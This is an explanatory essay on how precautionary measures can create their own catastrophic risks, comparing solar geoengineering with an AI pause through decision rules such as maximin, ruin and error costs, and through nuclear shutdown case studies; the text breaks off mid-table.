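# How precaution can create its own catastrophic risks in climate and AI policy

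## Precaution, extreme outcomes and the two policy cases

People take precautionary measures to prevent serious harms that are not yet certain. These measures can create new dangers, and a measure meant to prevent one catastrophe may risk causing another. A programme that cooled the Earth by reflecting sunlight would protect people from heat, but temperatures would rebound quickly if it suddenly stopped. A halt to the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would protect people from a system that its makers could not control, but it would also deprive people of the help that a well-behaved system might have given against pandemics or war.

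### Target risks and countervailing risks

A measure's *target risk* is the risk it is meant to reduce. A *countervailing risk* is one that the measure creates or increases. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener compared regulators with doctors, whose treatments help some patients and injure others. A ban on one pesticide may lead farmers to use another hazardous one. A ban on asbestos prevents cancers but may increase road deaths, because asbestos made very good brake linings.

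Airbags are the best-documented of these examples. Wiener cites official American figures showing that, by 1997, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. The two were much the same device and served the same purpose, but driver-side airbags saved about 79 lives for each death they caused and passenger-side airbags saved about five.

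Wiener does not oppose regulation, and thinks risk regulation had almost certainly done more good than harm over the previous three decades. Wiener also warns that some alleged side effects are exaggerated. For example, a worker who cleans up a toxic site would have faced some danger in another job, so only the increase in danger counts. Regulation should maximize the reduction in the target risk minus the increase in countervailing risks, which may well mean accepting some side effects.

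Regulators could count the deaths from airbags, and engineers could change the design. Catastrophes offer much less opportunity to learn from experience. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, argues that the most extreme global risks are too rare for regulators to learn from and too destructive to wait for. Wiener considers this the strongest case for acting in advance, but adds that the precautions may themselves pose "catastrophe–catastrophe trade-offs". Weighing such a trade-off requires putting numbers on events that have never happened. Two ideas from probability help with this, but both are easy to misuse.

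### Fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers extreme outcomes. In a *fat tail*, the probability of an outcome falls slowly as its size increases, roughly as a power of that size. In a thin tail, the probability falls exponentially or faster, as in a bell curve.

The economist Martin Weitzman showed how much can depend on the difference in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2010). He looked at climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles and stays doubled. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put the likely range at 2 to 4.5°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. Weitzman fitted two probability curves to this. Both give a 50% chance that sensitivity is at least 3°C and a 15% chance that it is at least 4.5°C, so they are hard to tell apart over the range scientists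 discuss most.

At 10°C, the fat-tailed curve gives a chance of 0.014, or about one in 70, while the thin-tailed curve gives about 7 in 10 million. This roughly 20,000-fold difference comes entirely from the shape Weitzman chose for the part of the curve where there are almost no data.

The gap arises because the two curves fall at different rates. On the fat-tailed curve, the chance of exceeding *s* degrees is proportional to *s* to the power −2.97, so doubling the threshold divides the chance by about eight, whether from 3°C to 6°C or from 10°C to 20°C. The thin-tailed curve falls exponentially with the square of the distance from 3°C, so doubling the threshold from 6°C to 12°C divides the chance by tens of millions.

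Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, does not claim to know which curve is right, and calls any such fitting above 4.5°C "little more than conjectural speculation". One modest piece of evidence supports the fat tail. The IPCC had cited 22 published distributions of climate sensitivity. Each gave a value that sensitivity had a 5% chance of exceeding, and the median of these values was 6.4°C. The fat-tailed curve agrees with this, whereas the thin-tailed curve puts the chance of exceeding 6.4°C at about 1%. But agreement at 6.4°C is little evidence for which curve is right at 10°C, where they differ by a factor of 20,000.

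The shape of the probability curve matters because harm also grows with temperature. Weitzman compares how fast probabilities fall with how fast damages rise. With the fat-tailed curve, if each doubling of warming makes the damage more than about eight times worse, the more extreme outcomes add more to the expected loss than the milder ones. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is a formal and much-disputed version of this idea. This reasoning is a serious argument for spending heavily to avoid the worst outcomes.

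A precaution can have a fat tail too, so a given remedy is not necessarily safe. One of Weitzman's closing questions in his lecture slides, *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), is whether to beware of fighting fat-tailed problems "with fat-tailed solutions". On the same slide, he asks whether geoengineering might have a niche role as a last resort.

### Hazard rates

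Tails describe how bad an outcome may be. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. It is the useful quantity for studying when a catastrophe may come and how much danger builds up while people wait.

Engineers use hazard rates for pumps and microprocessors, and the standard formula appears in NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the American standards institute. Add up the hazard rate over a period to get the cumulative hazard *H*. If the rate is constant, *H* is just the rate times the number of years. The probability that the catastrophe happens within the period is then

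P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hypothetical hazard of 0.5% a year that lasts for 50 years gives *H* = 0.005 × 50 = 0.25, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22.1%. Adding the annual risks would give 25%, which is too high because it counts risk in years after the catastrophe has struck. The two figures are nearly equal when *H* is small.

If two catastrophes are independent, their hazards add, because the chance of escaping both is the product of the chances of escaping each. Suppose a precaution cuts the hazard above from 0.5% to 0.2% a year but raises the hazard of a different, equally bad catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.3%. An analyst who looks only at the target risk sees the 50-year probability fall from 22.1% to 9.5%. But the combined hazard falls only from 0.6% to 0.5% a year, and the 50-year chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 25.9% to 22.1%. The precaution is still worth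 having on these figures. If it had raised the second hazard above 0.4%, it would have done more harm than good, which an analyst looking only at the target risk would have missed.

Real hazards change from year to year and are seldom independent. Warming may make war more likely, for example, and Wiener notes that the joint effects of several stresses may amplify or offset one another. The formula converts assumed rates into probabilities, so the rates must come from elsewhere.

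### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight, without removing greenhouse gases. The most studied form is stratospheric aerosol injection, which spreads reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. According to SRM360's *Navigating Plan C*, an introduction for general readers, this method could cool the planet substantially, but some regions would probably see larger changes in rainfall than climate change alone would bring. The particles could also delay the recovery of the ozone layer.

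The method uses particles to offset warming by letting less sunlight in, but it doesn't remove the greenhouse gases that trap heat. Carbon dioxide also continues to acidify the oceans. If emissions continue, more particles will be needed to hold the temperature steady.

Carbon dioxide also stays in the atmosphere long after emissions end. Weitzman summarises calculations by the atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon and colleagues, in which about 70% of the rise in carbon dioxide above its pre-industrial level remained after a century of zero emissions, and about 40% after a thousand years. A peak of 800 parts per million would fall to roughly 650 in a hundred years, compared with a pre-industrial level of 280. A society that relied on reflecting sunlight to offset much of its warming would therefore have to continue the programme for a very long time or remove the carbon dioxide.

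If large-scale solar geoengineering stopped suddenly and stayed off, the warming it had masked would arrive rapidly. Researchers call this *termination shock*, and it is the characteristic countervailing risk of solar geoengineering. A short interruption is much less dangerous, because restarting within a few months could largely avoid the rapid warming, as SRM360 reports. The danger therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone would be able and willing to restart.

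Interest in the technology has spread beyond climate scientists. In *Planetary Power*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Lazard (2026) finds that states and private companies increasingly seem to pursue it for strategic advantage, while governance lags behind.

### A pause in AI

An *AI pause* is a deliberate halt to work on making frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, more capable. A pause is usually meant to reduce the risk that people lose control of such a system or that someone uses one to build a biological weapon. *AI delay* is a broader term for more capable AI arriving later than it otherwise would, which a pause would cause but a chip shortage could too.

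By late 2026, people in the AI industry were seriously discussing limits on the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability. In November, he disclosed a delay in the company's own training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The leaders of its rival OpenAI want laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards before each increase, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Slowing development is different from pausing it, and people who want one often reject the other.

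The countervailing risk of a pause is harder to see than termination shock, because a pause only prolongs people's exposure to dangers they already face. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Surgery may kill the patient, but without it a small daily risk of death accumulates, as the cumulative hazard *H* does. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that an AI far more capable than humans might cure their diseases and help prevent wars.

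Whether delay is worthwhile depends heavily on whose interests are counted. In his paper, Bostrom considers only people alive now, who lose a lot by waiting. In earlier work, from 2003, he counted all the generations that might ever live, and on that view even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

### The same word for opposite actions

When the present state of affairs is safe and somebody proposes a new product, the cautious course is normally to hold it back. Davies and Vinders (2025), in *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety*, a study of European Union law, find that precaution has no such obvious direction for solar geoengineering, where the choice is "between risk and risk". Critics want to forbid the technology because its side effects could be disastrous. Its early advocates proposed it as a precaution, to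 have ready if the climate approached catastrophe.

The AI debate has the same structure, and each of the four positions below has defenders who call it the careful one.

| Measure | Target risk | Countervailing risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy solar geoengineering | Extreme warming | Termination shock, shifted rainfall, conflict over its use |
| Ban solar geoengineering | The dangers of deployment | Extreme warming with no means of rapid cooling |
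| Pause AI | Loss of control, misuse | Longer exposure to disease, pandemics and war; a lead for less careful developers |
| Hasten AI that might protect people | Disease, pandemics, war, attacks with other AI | Loss of control or misuse of the hastened system |

Caution can mean either acting or holding back. The precautions include a vast intervention in the atmosphere in the climate case and stopping development in the AI case.

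Davies and Vinders accept that cutting emissions may well be safer than either deploying geoengineering or living with extreme warming. But Europe can cut its own emissions and still suffer from everyone else's, so a cautious government has to plan for the possibility that the cuts fail. They criticise the European Commission's scientific advisers for applying precaution to the risks of geoengineering but not to the risk of needing it and not having it. The advisers do seem to have left out half of the comparison, though the criticism doesn't settle how the full comparison would come out.

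AI policy has no agreed safe course comparable to cutting emissions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, since many years of slowdown may be necessary to make the risk very small. Lifland is responding to Amodei (2026), who supports a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. Both writers base their arguments on possible disasters, but they disagree about how likely each disaster is and how a pause would change those chances.

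Anyone judging a precautionary measure has to ask whether worst-case reasoning, applied equally to every option, can favor one course of action. The first step is to choose a rule, because a rule against every serious risk would, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued, forbid every option, including inaction. The next steps are to list the risks that the measure adds, estimate each one, and compare the options, which may all have extreme downsides. The last step is to design the measure so that people can stop or reverse it if the estimates turn out to be wrong.

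## Choosing a precautionary rule that does not forbid every option

Versions of the precautionary principle appear in at least 14 international documents, and their requirements differ greatly. One of the best-known strong versions is the Wingspread Statement, which a meeting of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in Wisconsin in 1998. According to the Science and Environmental Health Network's *The Precautionary Principle* (1998), the statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

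### The paralysis argument

Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), takes the strong principle to demand regulation of anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however expensive the regulation. The evidence has to clear only a low bar of scientific plausibility. Sunstein's complaint is that this rule "leads in no direction at all". The argument has three premises:

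1. The rule forbids any course of action that may plausibly cause serious harm.
2. Regulating is a course of action, and so is doing nothing, so the rule covers both.
3. In the cases that people argue about, every course of action may plausibly cause serious harm.

It follows that the rule forbids everything, including doing nothing.

Sunstein focuses mostly on showing that regulation can be dangerous. It can deprive people of benefits, as when strict testing of medicines keeps bad drugs off the market but also delays good ones. It can also push people towards something worse. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency worried that a strict limit on arsenic in drinking water would close local water companies and leave people with private wells that contained more arsenic.

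A costly regulation may also cause deaths by making people poorer, which harms their health. Sunstein cites one estimate of a death for every $7.25 million spent and another of a death for every $15 million. The arsenic limit would have cost over $200 million a year, which implies about 28 deaths on the first estimate and 13 on the second. The limit might have saved more than 100 lives a year, or as few as five. On the least favourable figures, it would have caused more deaths than it prevented. Other economists think such deaths unlikely, and Sunstein does not endorse either estimate. But the strong principle requires only that a harm be plausible, as this one is.

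Deploying solar geoengineering, banning it, pausing AI and proceeding with AI each carry a plausible risk of catastrophe, so the strong precautionary principle forbids all four.

Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle seems to offer guidance because people look at one risk at a time. They mind losses more than forgone gains, think of nature as benign, and fear the dangers that come easily to mind. These habits would explain why many people see a geoengineering ban or an AI pause as the cautious choice. They can easily picture the harm from a rogue machine, but they are less likely to count a ten-year delay in finding a cure as a loss, because nobody has the cure yet. They may be right to favor a ban or a pause, but their sense of which option is cautious is poor evidence of which is safer.

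Some defenders of the precautionary principle deny that it has to cover the precaution's own risks. The philosopher Per Sandin gives the example of a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics as a precaution against infection, and argues that resistant bacteria are irrelevant in that context. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and significant harm. Other defenders hold that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it, so doing nothing is morally safer. But Steel points out that regulating is itself a government action, so any harm it causes falls under the weightier duty. On this view, a government would be responsible for deaths caused by its AI pause, just as it would be for the side effects of its geoengineering.

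### Manson's objection

Sunstein relies on facts about actual regulations, so his argument leaves open the possibility of a precaution with no serious side effects. The philosopher Neil Manson's objection rules this out. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that Manson finds three parts in every version of the principle: how bad the harm must be, how much must be known about the link between the activity and the harm, and what remedy to apply. In the version Manson calls the "catastrophe principle", the harm is catastrophic and its mere possibility is enough to require the remedy.

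The catastrophe principle has the same flaw as Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that the possibility of eternal suffering is reason enough to believe in the Christian God. An old reply is that there are many possible gods. Perhaps God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe out of self-interest, in which case the wager is an equally good argument against belief. Similarly, any remedy the catastrophe principle requires might itself cause a catastrophe. An AI pause might prevent the invention of the one system that could have stopped a plague, so the principle both requires the pause and forbids it.

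Requiring some evidence of harm before a precautionary rule applies excludes purely speculative dangers, but the rule can still forbid every option. European Union law has such a requirement. Davies and Vinders report that purely hypothetical fears cannot justify a precautionary measure there. Steel notes that the rule still contradicts itself whenever the side effects of the precaution meet the same evidence threshold. This happens with geoengineering research, where Davies and Vinders find plausible routes to harm both from doing the research and from not doing it.

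Turner and Hartzell warn that if the threshold is raised too far, the principle will no longer apply to the uncertain dangers it was meant for. For example, the evidence that pandemics and wars kill people is much better than the evidence that people will lose control of an AI, so a rising threshold would exclude loss of control first. A defender of the pause could reply that nobody has comparable evidence that advanced AI would prevent those pandemics and wars. If both claims fall below the threshold, the rule gives no guidance on AI.

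### Weak versions and the catastrophic harm principle

The 1992 Rio Declaration, from a United Nations conference, requires much less. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein considers this weak kind of principle a truism, but a useful one. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that people should not take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was really a problem.

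Under the Rio wording, nobody can reject an AI pause merely because loss of control is unproven, or reject geoengineering merely because extreme warming is unproven. But as Turner and Hartzell observe, a government that does nothing still complies, provided it doesn't use scientific uncertainty as its excuse. Deciding whether to act requires working out what is "cost-effective", and the Rio wording doesn't provide the comparison of costs and benefits needed to do that.

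Sunstein later proposed something stronger, but only for the worst harms. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, holds that when catastrophic outcomes are possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst cases. There are three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a truly catastrophic loss matters, even when it is improbable. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And sometimes nobody can attach probabilities to the outcomes at all. (A companion principle, for irreversible harms, rests on the value of keeping options open.)

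This principle works well when the precaution has only modest side effects, since it sets them aside to focus on the catastrophe. It helps less with the four options here, because each has a possible catastrophe of its own. The reasons behind the principle don't favour one side either. Politicians may well neglect extreme warming because it is decades away, but they could neglect termination shock for the same reason, since it might also come decades after the first particles are released.

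### Maximin

Several philosophers have tried to make precaution exact with *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires no probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would do well to choose the second option, which is the maximin choice.

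In other cases maximin is far too timid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first and gives up the chance of 15 to avoid a drop from 6 to 5. Gardiner, who adapts a proposal by John Rawls, therefore uses maximin only under four conditions:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
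- The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic.

The guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable, or there would be little point in securing it. Gardiner thinks climate change meets the conditions, because unchecked warming may be catastrophic and the world economy can afford to stabilize emissions.

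Steel objects that these conditions make the choice too easy. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and has almost no downside, it is also the right choice under many rules that usually conflict with maximin. The easy case therefore doesn't help us decide which rule to follow in a hard one.

One such rival is *minimax regret*, which compares how far each option could fall short of the best achievable outcome and picks the one whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm the animals that drink the water. Hansson assigns that harm a value of −5 and the death of the lake a value of −12.

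| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst entry is −17 for adding the chemical and −12 for doing nothing, so maximin favors leaving the lake alone. Regret is the gap between an entry and the best entry in the same column. Doing nothing could lead to a regret of 7, if the chemical would have saved the lake, while adding the chemical could lead to a regret of at most 5, so minimax regret favors adding it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson defends maximin as the proper precautionary rule, while Chisholm and Clarke defend minimax regret. The lake case, on which the two rules disagree, is a reasonable simplified version of the geoengineering problem.

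Gardiner's conditions fail for all four options in the climate and AI cases. None of the options guarantees an acceptable minimum, and people care a great deal about the cures that an AI pause might delay. Without those conditions, the answer maximin gives depends on which worst cases are considered. If proceeding with AI could end in extinction and the worst that could happen during a pause is a war with survivors, maximin ranks the pause higher. If an engineered pandemic could kill everyone during the pause, or a careless developer could build the same fatal AI after it, the worst cases are equally bad and maximin ranks the two options equally.

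Sunstein returns to maximin for cases of *Knightian uncertainty*, in which people know the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Economists often object that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this objection depends on probabilities, which people don't have in these cases. But he thinks pure cases are rare, because regulators can usually at least place a risk within a range, such as 1% to 5%.

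Sunstein also replaces Gardiner's conditions by asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a new technology would, compared with a ban, gain a country $2 billion a year at best and lose it $10 million at worst. A country following maximin would ban the technology. Sunstein would probably allow it, since a country can bear a loss of $10 million. This reasoning requires a rough idea of the size of each outcome, but no probabilities.

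Sunstein accepts that eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean losing extraordinary gains, but he ends by endorsing strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability, including from AI, when it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. If people take too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". That attitude is sensible when a precaution only wastes money, but much less so when it might itself cause a catastrophe. Sunstein himself lists the creation of new uncertain risks among the serious problems with maximin in his abstract.

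### Steel's consistency test

Steel thinks the precautionary principle can avoid contradiction without being limited to easy cases. In his account, each version of the principle specifies the harm and evidence required for action and the remedy to use. A precaution must also be proportionate, which for Steel means passing two tests. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test. Steel adds that uncertainty should not justify endless delay.

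The consistency test applies the same scrutiny to the precaution as to the danger, which gives people a reason to look beyond outright bans. For example, strict security rules for AI laboratories might pass the test where a long pause fails, because they would probably delay medical progress less.

But people can still choose the settings that suit them. A version triggered by very rapid warming forbids deploying geoengineering, because of termination shock, but allows a ban. A version triggered by dangerous warming that would happen without any further accident forbids the ban if emissions stay high, but allows deployment, since termination shock happens only if somebody stops the programme. In AI, a version triggered only by human extinction will probably support a pause. One triggered by millions of deaths may forbid the pause too, because of the diseases that AI might have cured. These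 versions are each consistent but disagree with one another, and Steel's tests alone are not enough to identify the right one.

Steel draws on history to argue that regulation should lean towards precaution to correct for delay. His review of past cases, as summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds that long delays in responding to emerging threats often led to serious and lasting harm. Many supposed examples of excessive precaution were mild, such as a warning label on products that contained saccharin. These cases are good evidence about measures like warning labels, which have small side effects and are fairly easy to undo, but they provide little evidence about a vast programme to cool the planet or a pause that lasts for decades.

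### When both options can end in ruin

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and their co-authors argue that ordinary weighing of costs and benefits is fine for harms that people can survive and learn from, but not for *ruin*, a harm from which a system cannot recover. LSE's essay *Risky Business* makes the same argument and calls the precautionary principle decisive when one of the uncertain risks is ruin. It adds that more uncertainty strengthens the case for precaution by widening the scope for harm.

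Ruin is special largely because even a small risk of it grows with repetition. If an activity carries a 1% chance of ruin each time, the chance of surviving 100 rounds is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. After 500 rounds it is below 1%. Ruin also makes the profits from earlier rounds worthless. When one option carries this risk and the other doesn't, the precautionary rule is clear and persuasive.

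It stops being clear when both options can end in ruin. Take some invented figures. Building advanced AI now carries a 10% chance of ruin, and if it goes well, the AI ends all other dangers. A pause of 50 years would give researchers time to reduce the 10% to 4%, but during the pause there is a small annual hazard, *h*, of ruin from war or pandemics. The total chance of ruin with the pause is

1 − 0.96 × e^(−50*h*)

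If *h* is 0.1% a year, this comes to 8.7%, and pausing is safer than proceeding. If *h* is 0.2%, it comes to 13.1%, and proceeding is safer. The two options are equally risky when *h* is about 0.13% a year, but nobody can measure such a hazard that precisely. A rule that forbids any risk of ruin forbids both options. Treating ruin as an infinite loss doesn't help, because both options then have infinite expected losses.

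The rule can still favor one option if ruin is defined more narrowly. If only extinction counts, most wars and pandemics no longer weigh against the pause, so it looks better. Many of them still do under a definition that includes the collapse of civilization. The definition also matters for geoengineering, where neither option is likely to kill everyone but either might permanently destroy ecosystems.

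A defender of the rule could also say that new dangers deserve more suspicion than old ones. Taleb and his co-authors warn, in a passage that Sunstein quotes, that a lack of observed harm "does not show absence of hidden risks", and they object to exposing an entire system to something whose potential harm nobody understands. This argument would count against deploying geoengineering and against proceeding with AI. It is a reasonable tie-breaker, but it assumes that the alternative is familiar and tested. An atmosphere with this much carbon dioxide is new to human civilization. The record of about 80 years without a global nuclear war is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the annual hazard were a constant 3.7%, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting through 80 years unharmed, so the record is good evidence only against higher hazards.

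### Weighing two kinds of mistake

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, starts from the two ways a decision can go wrong. A government may block an AI system that would have been harmless, or allow one that turns out to be harmful. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the latest evidence, that the system is harmful. Let *B* be the extra cost of blocking a harmless system rather than allowing it, and *A* the extra cost of allowing a harmful system rather than blocking it. To minimize the expected cost, the government should block the system when the evidence is more than

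((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*B* / *A*)

times as likely to appear if the system is harmful as if it is harmless.

Suppose *p* is 10%, *B* is 1 and *A* is 100, in some common unit of harm. The threshold is 9 × 1/100, or 0.09. The government should then block the system unless the evidence is at least 11 times as likely to come from a harmless system as from a harmful one. This strongly precautionary policy follows from comparing expected harms when one harm is much larger than the other.

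Now suppose that blocking has a countervailing risk with an expected cost of 30, whether or not the system is harmful. This raises *B* to 31 and lowers *A* to 70, so the threshold becomes 9 × 31/70, or about 4. The government should then block the system only if the evidence points fairly strongly towards harm. If the evidence can't distinguish harmful systems from harmless ones, the ratio is 1, so the government should block the system in the first example and allow it in the second. The decision changes when the countervailing risk has an expected cost of about 9.

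This also helps explain why the AI debate is so polarized. When the evidence is weak, people's conclusions depend almost entirely on their prior beliefs and how bad they think each mistake would be. Two people with moderately different estimates can end up with one demanding a halt and the other demanding no restrictions.

The method has serious limits. It needs finite costs, so it doesn't work for someone who considers extinction infinitely bad and refuses any trade-off. It also needs a specific measure and a list of consequences. A regulator can draw up such a list for a medical device with one purpose, but a general-purpose AI has so many uses, including criminal ones, that any list will be incomplete and people will dispute the costs on it.

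The table applies each rule to the two choices.

| Rule | Deploy or ban geoengineering? | Pause or proceed with AI? | Extra premise that gives an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong principle | Forbids both | Forbids both | Only one side's risks count |
| Catastrophe principle (mere possibility) | Forbids both | Forbids both | Some remedy cannot possibly cause a catastrophe |
| Weak principle | No answer | No answer | A separate comparison of costs and benefits |
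| Catastrophic harm principle | Supports precautions against both | Supports precautions against both | The catastrophic risk lies mostly on one side |
| Maximin under Gardiner's conditions | Does not apply | Does not apply | One option guarantees an acceptable outcome, and its rivals offer little extra of value |
| Steel's consistency and efficiency | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | How much harm and evidence should trigger the principle |
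| Ruin rule | Forbids both if both risk ruin | Forbids both if both risk ruin | Only one option can end in ruin, or new dangers count for more |
| Error costs | Gives an answer | Gives an answer | Probabilities and finite costs for both mistakes |

The error-cost method is the most useful of these for judging an actual measure, even though its inputs are the hardest to supply. It treats the countervailing risk and the target risk alike, and it shows how large the countervailing risk would have to be to change the decision. The calculation must start with a list of the harms that the precaution might add.

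## Listing the risks a precaution adds

To use the error-cost method, an analyst needs to know how each option affects every serious risk, including risks that nobody had in mind when they proposed the measure. Before listing these risks, the analyst has to define the options and decide what to compare them with.

### Options and baselines

"An AI pause" is too vague to assess. A six-month halt in one country has very different side effects from a worldwide halt that lasts until researchers can show that a system is safe. The analyst has to specify who stops, what they stop doing, for how long, and what would end the halt. It also helps to include improved versions of each option. A pause combined with better pandemic defences leaves people less exposed than a pause alone, so a list with only the basic pause makes pausing look worse than it needs to.

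The risk that a measure adds is the risk with it minus the risk without it, over the same period. The baseline is therefore what would happen without the measure, not the present, which people often use instead. Without geoengineering, the planet keeps warming for as long as emissions continue. If AI development isn't paused, developers keep building more capable AI and safety researchers keep working.

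The choice of baseline can determine the conclusion. An AI pause does no harm compared with today's world, because people keep everything they already have. But if the baseline is a world in which advanced AI arrives on time and works well, the harm from the pause includes all the deaths the AI would have prevented. A fair baseline includes both the chance that AI goes well and the chance that it goes badly. If nobody knows how AI will develop, the analyst can try several trajectories and see whether the conclusion changes.

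### Graham and Wiener's classification

In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener classify countervailing risks by whether they are of the same kind as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people.

| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of risk | *Risk offset*: a pause stops one laboratory from losing control of its AI, but a less careful developer later loses control of another | *Risk transfer*: particles cool the planet today, but a later generation suffers rapid warming when the programme stops |
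| Different kind of risk | *Risk substitution*: a pause prevents loss of control but leaves people exposed to pandemics for longer | *Risk transformation*: particles protect one region from heat but reduce rainfall in another |

The classification is mainly useful for finding risks that an analyst might otherwise miss. Someone worried about rogue AI will readily think of other ways a precaution could lead to rogue AI, but may need prompting to look for a different harm to different people. The classification also helps analysts decide how to compare risks. In a risk offset, they can subtract the added harm from the harm prevented because both are of the same kind. Comparing different kinds of harm requires a common measure, such as years of life lost. And when the risk moves to other people, a precaution that saves lives overall may still be unjust, particularly if those people are foreigners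 or future generations with no say in it.

Whether two risks are the same kind depends on how broadly the analyst describes them. Termination shock and ordinary warming are the same kind of risk if the category is "heat", but different kinds if the analyst also considers the speed of warming. Classifying risks this way doesn't show how likely they are.

### How precautions create risks

Five mechanisms account for many of the entries. The most familiar is substitution, where people replace what the government has restricted with something else, like the farmers who switch to another hazardous pesticide. Graham and Wiener use the term more broadly. A restriction can also remove protection that people had or would have had, which is the main worry about delaying AI.

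Some precautions are safe only while somebody maintains them. Solar geoengineering is the extreme case, since stopping it suddenly could cause termination shock, but a flood wall also becomes dangerous if people build houses behind it and later stop maintaining it. Other precautions shift an activity to less careful actors. A country with strict rules might ban geoengineering research and leave the field to states or companies with looser rules, and critics of an AI pause expect something similar. Enforcing a ban may also require new inspection and surveillance powers, which officials can abuse and may keep after the danger has passed.

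Economists and climate scientists have measured substitution and lost protection in large precautions that governments actually took.

### Japan's nuclear shutdown

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and burned more imported fossil fuel. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the consequences in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). According to Jarvis's summary in *Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation* (2020), the shutdown raised electricity prices, which led people to use less energy, and this caused substantially more deaths in very cold weather, from which affordable heating had protected people.

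Some regions had relied on nuclear power more than others, so prices rose by different amounts. The economists used these differences to estimate how prices affected electricity use and deaths. They estimated that higher prices caused about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28% of the population. The estimate covers only the effect of prices in cold weather, so it leaves out any deaths from the extra air pollution.

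They compare this figure with the accident's death toll of about 1,232 from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. This is the wrong comparison for judging the shutdown, which came after the accident and could only lower the chance of future ones. The study does not estimate that benefit. The evacuation was itself a precaution, so its deaths are another example of a countervailing risk. The government was also urging people to save electricity at the time, which makes the effect of prices harder to isolate.

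### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany also closed reactors in response to Fukushima, and in this case economists did compare the harm with the accidents avoided. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimate that the policy cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution.

The researchers trained a machine-learning model on hourly records from power plants between 2010 and 2019 and used it to predict how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. In the 2020 version, which Jarvis included in a doctoral thesis, the phase-out removed about 56 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 17 of these and net imports 14, while lignite (a soft brown coal) and gas replaced about six each. Wind and solar supplied another 15, but this figure is an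 assumption about how much the phase-out encouraged new investment.

Burning more coal caused an estimated 700 additional deaths a year. As a check, the researchers also estimated the effect from air-quality monitors near the power plants. That method gave about 370 deaths, roughly half as many, though still a substantial toll. The central estimates of the annual costs were:

| Effect of the phase-out | Cost (€ billion a year) |
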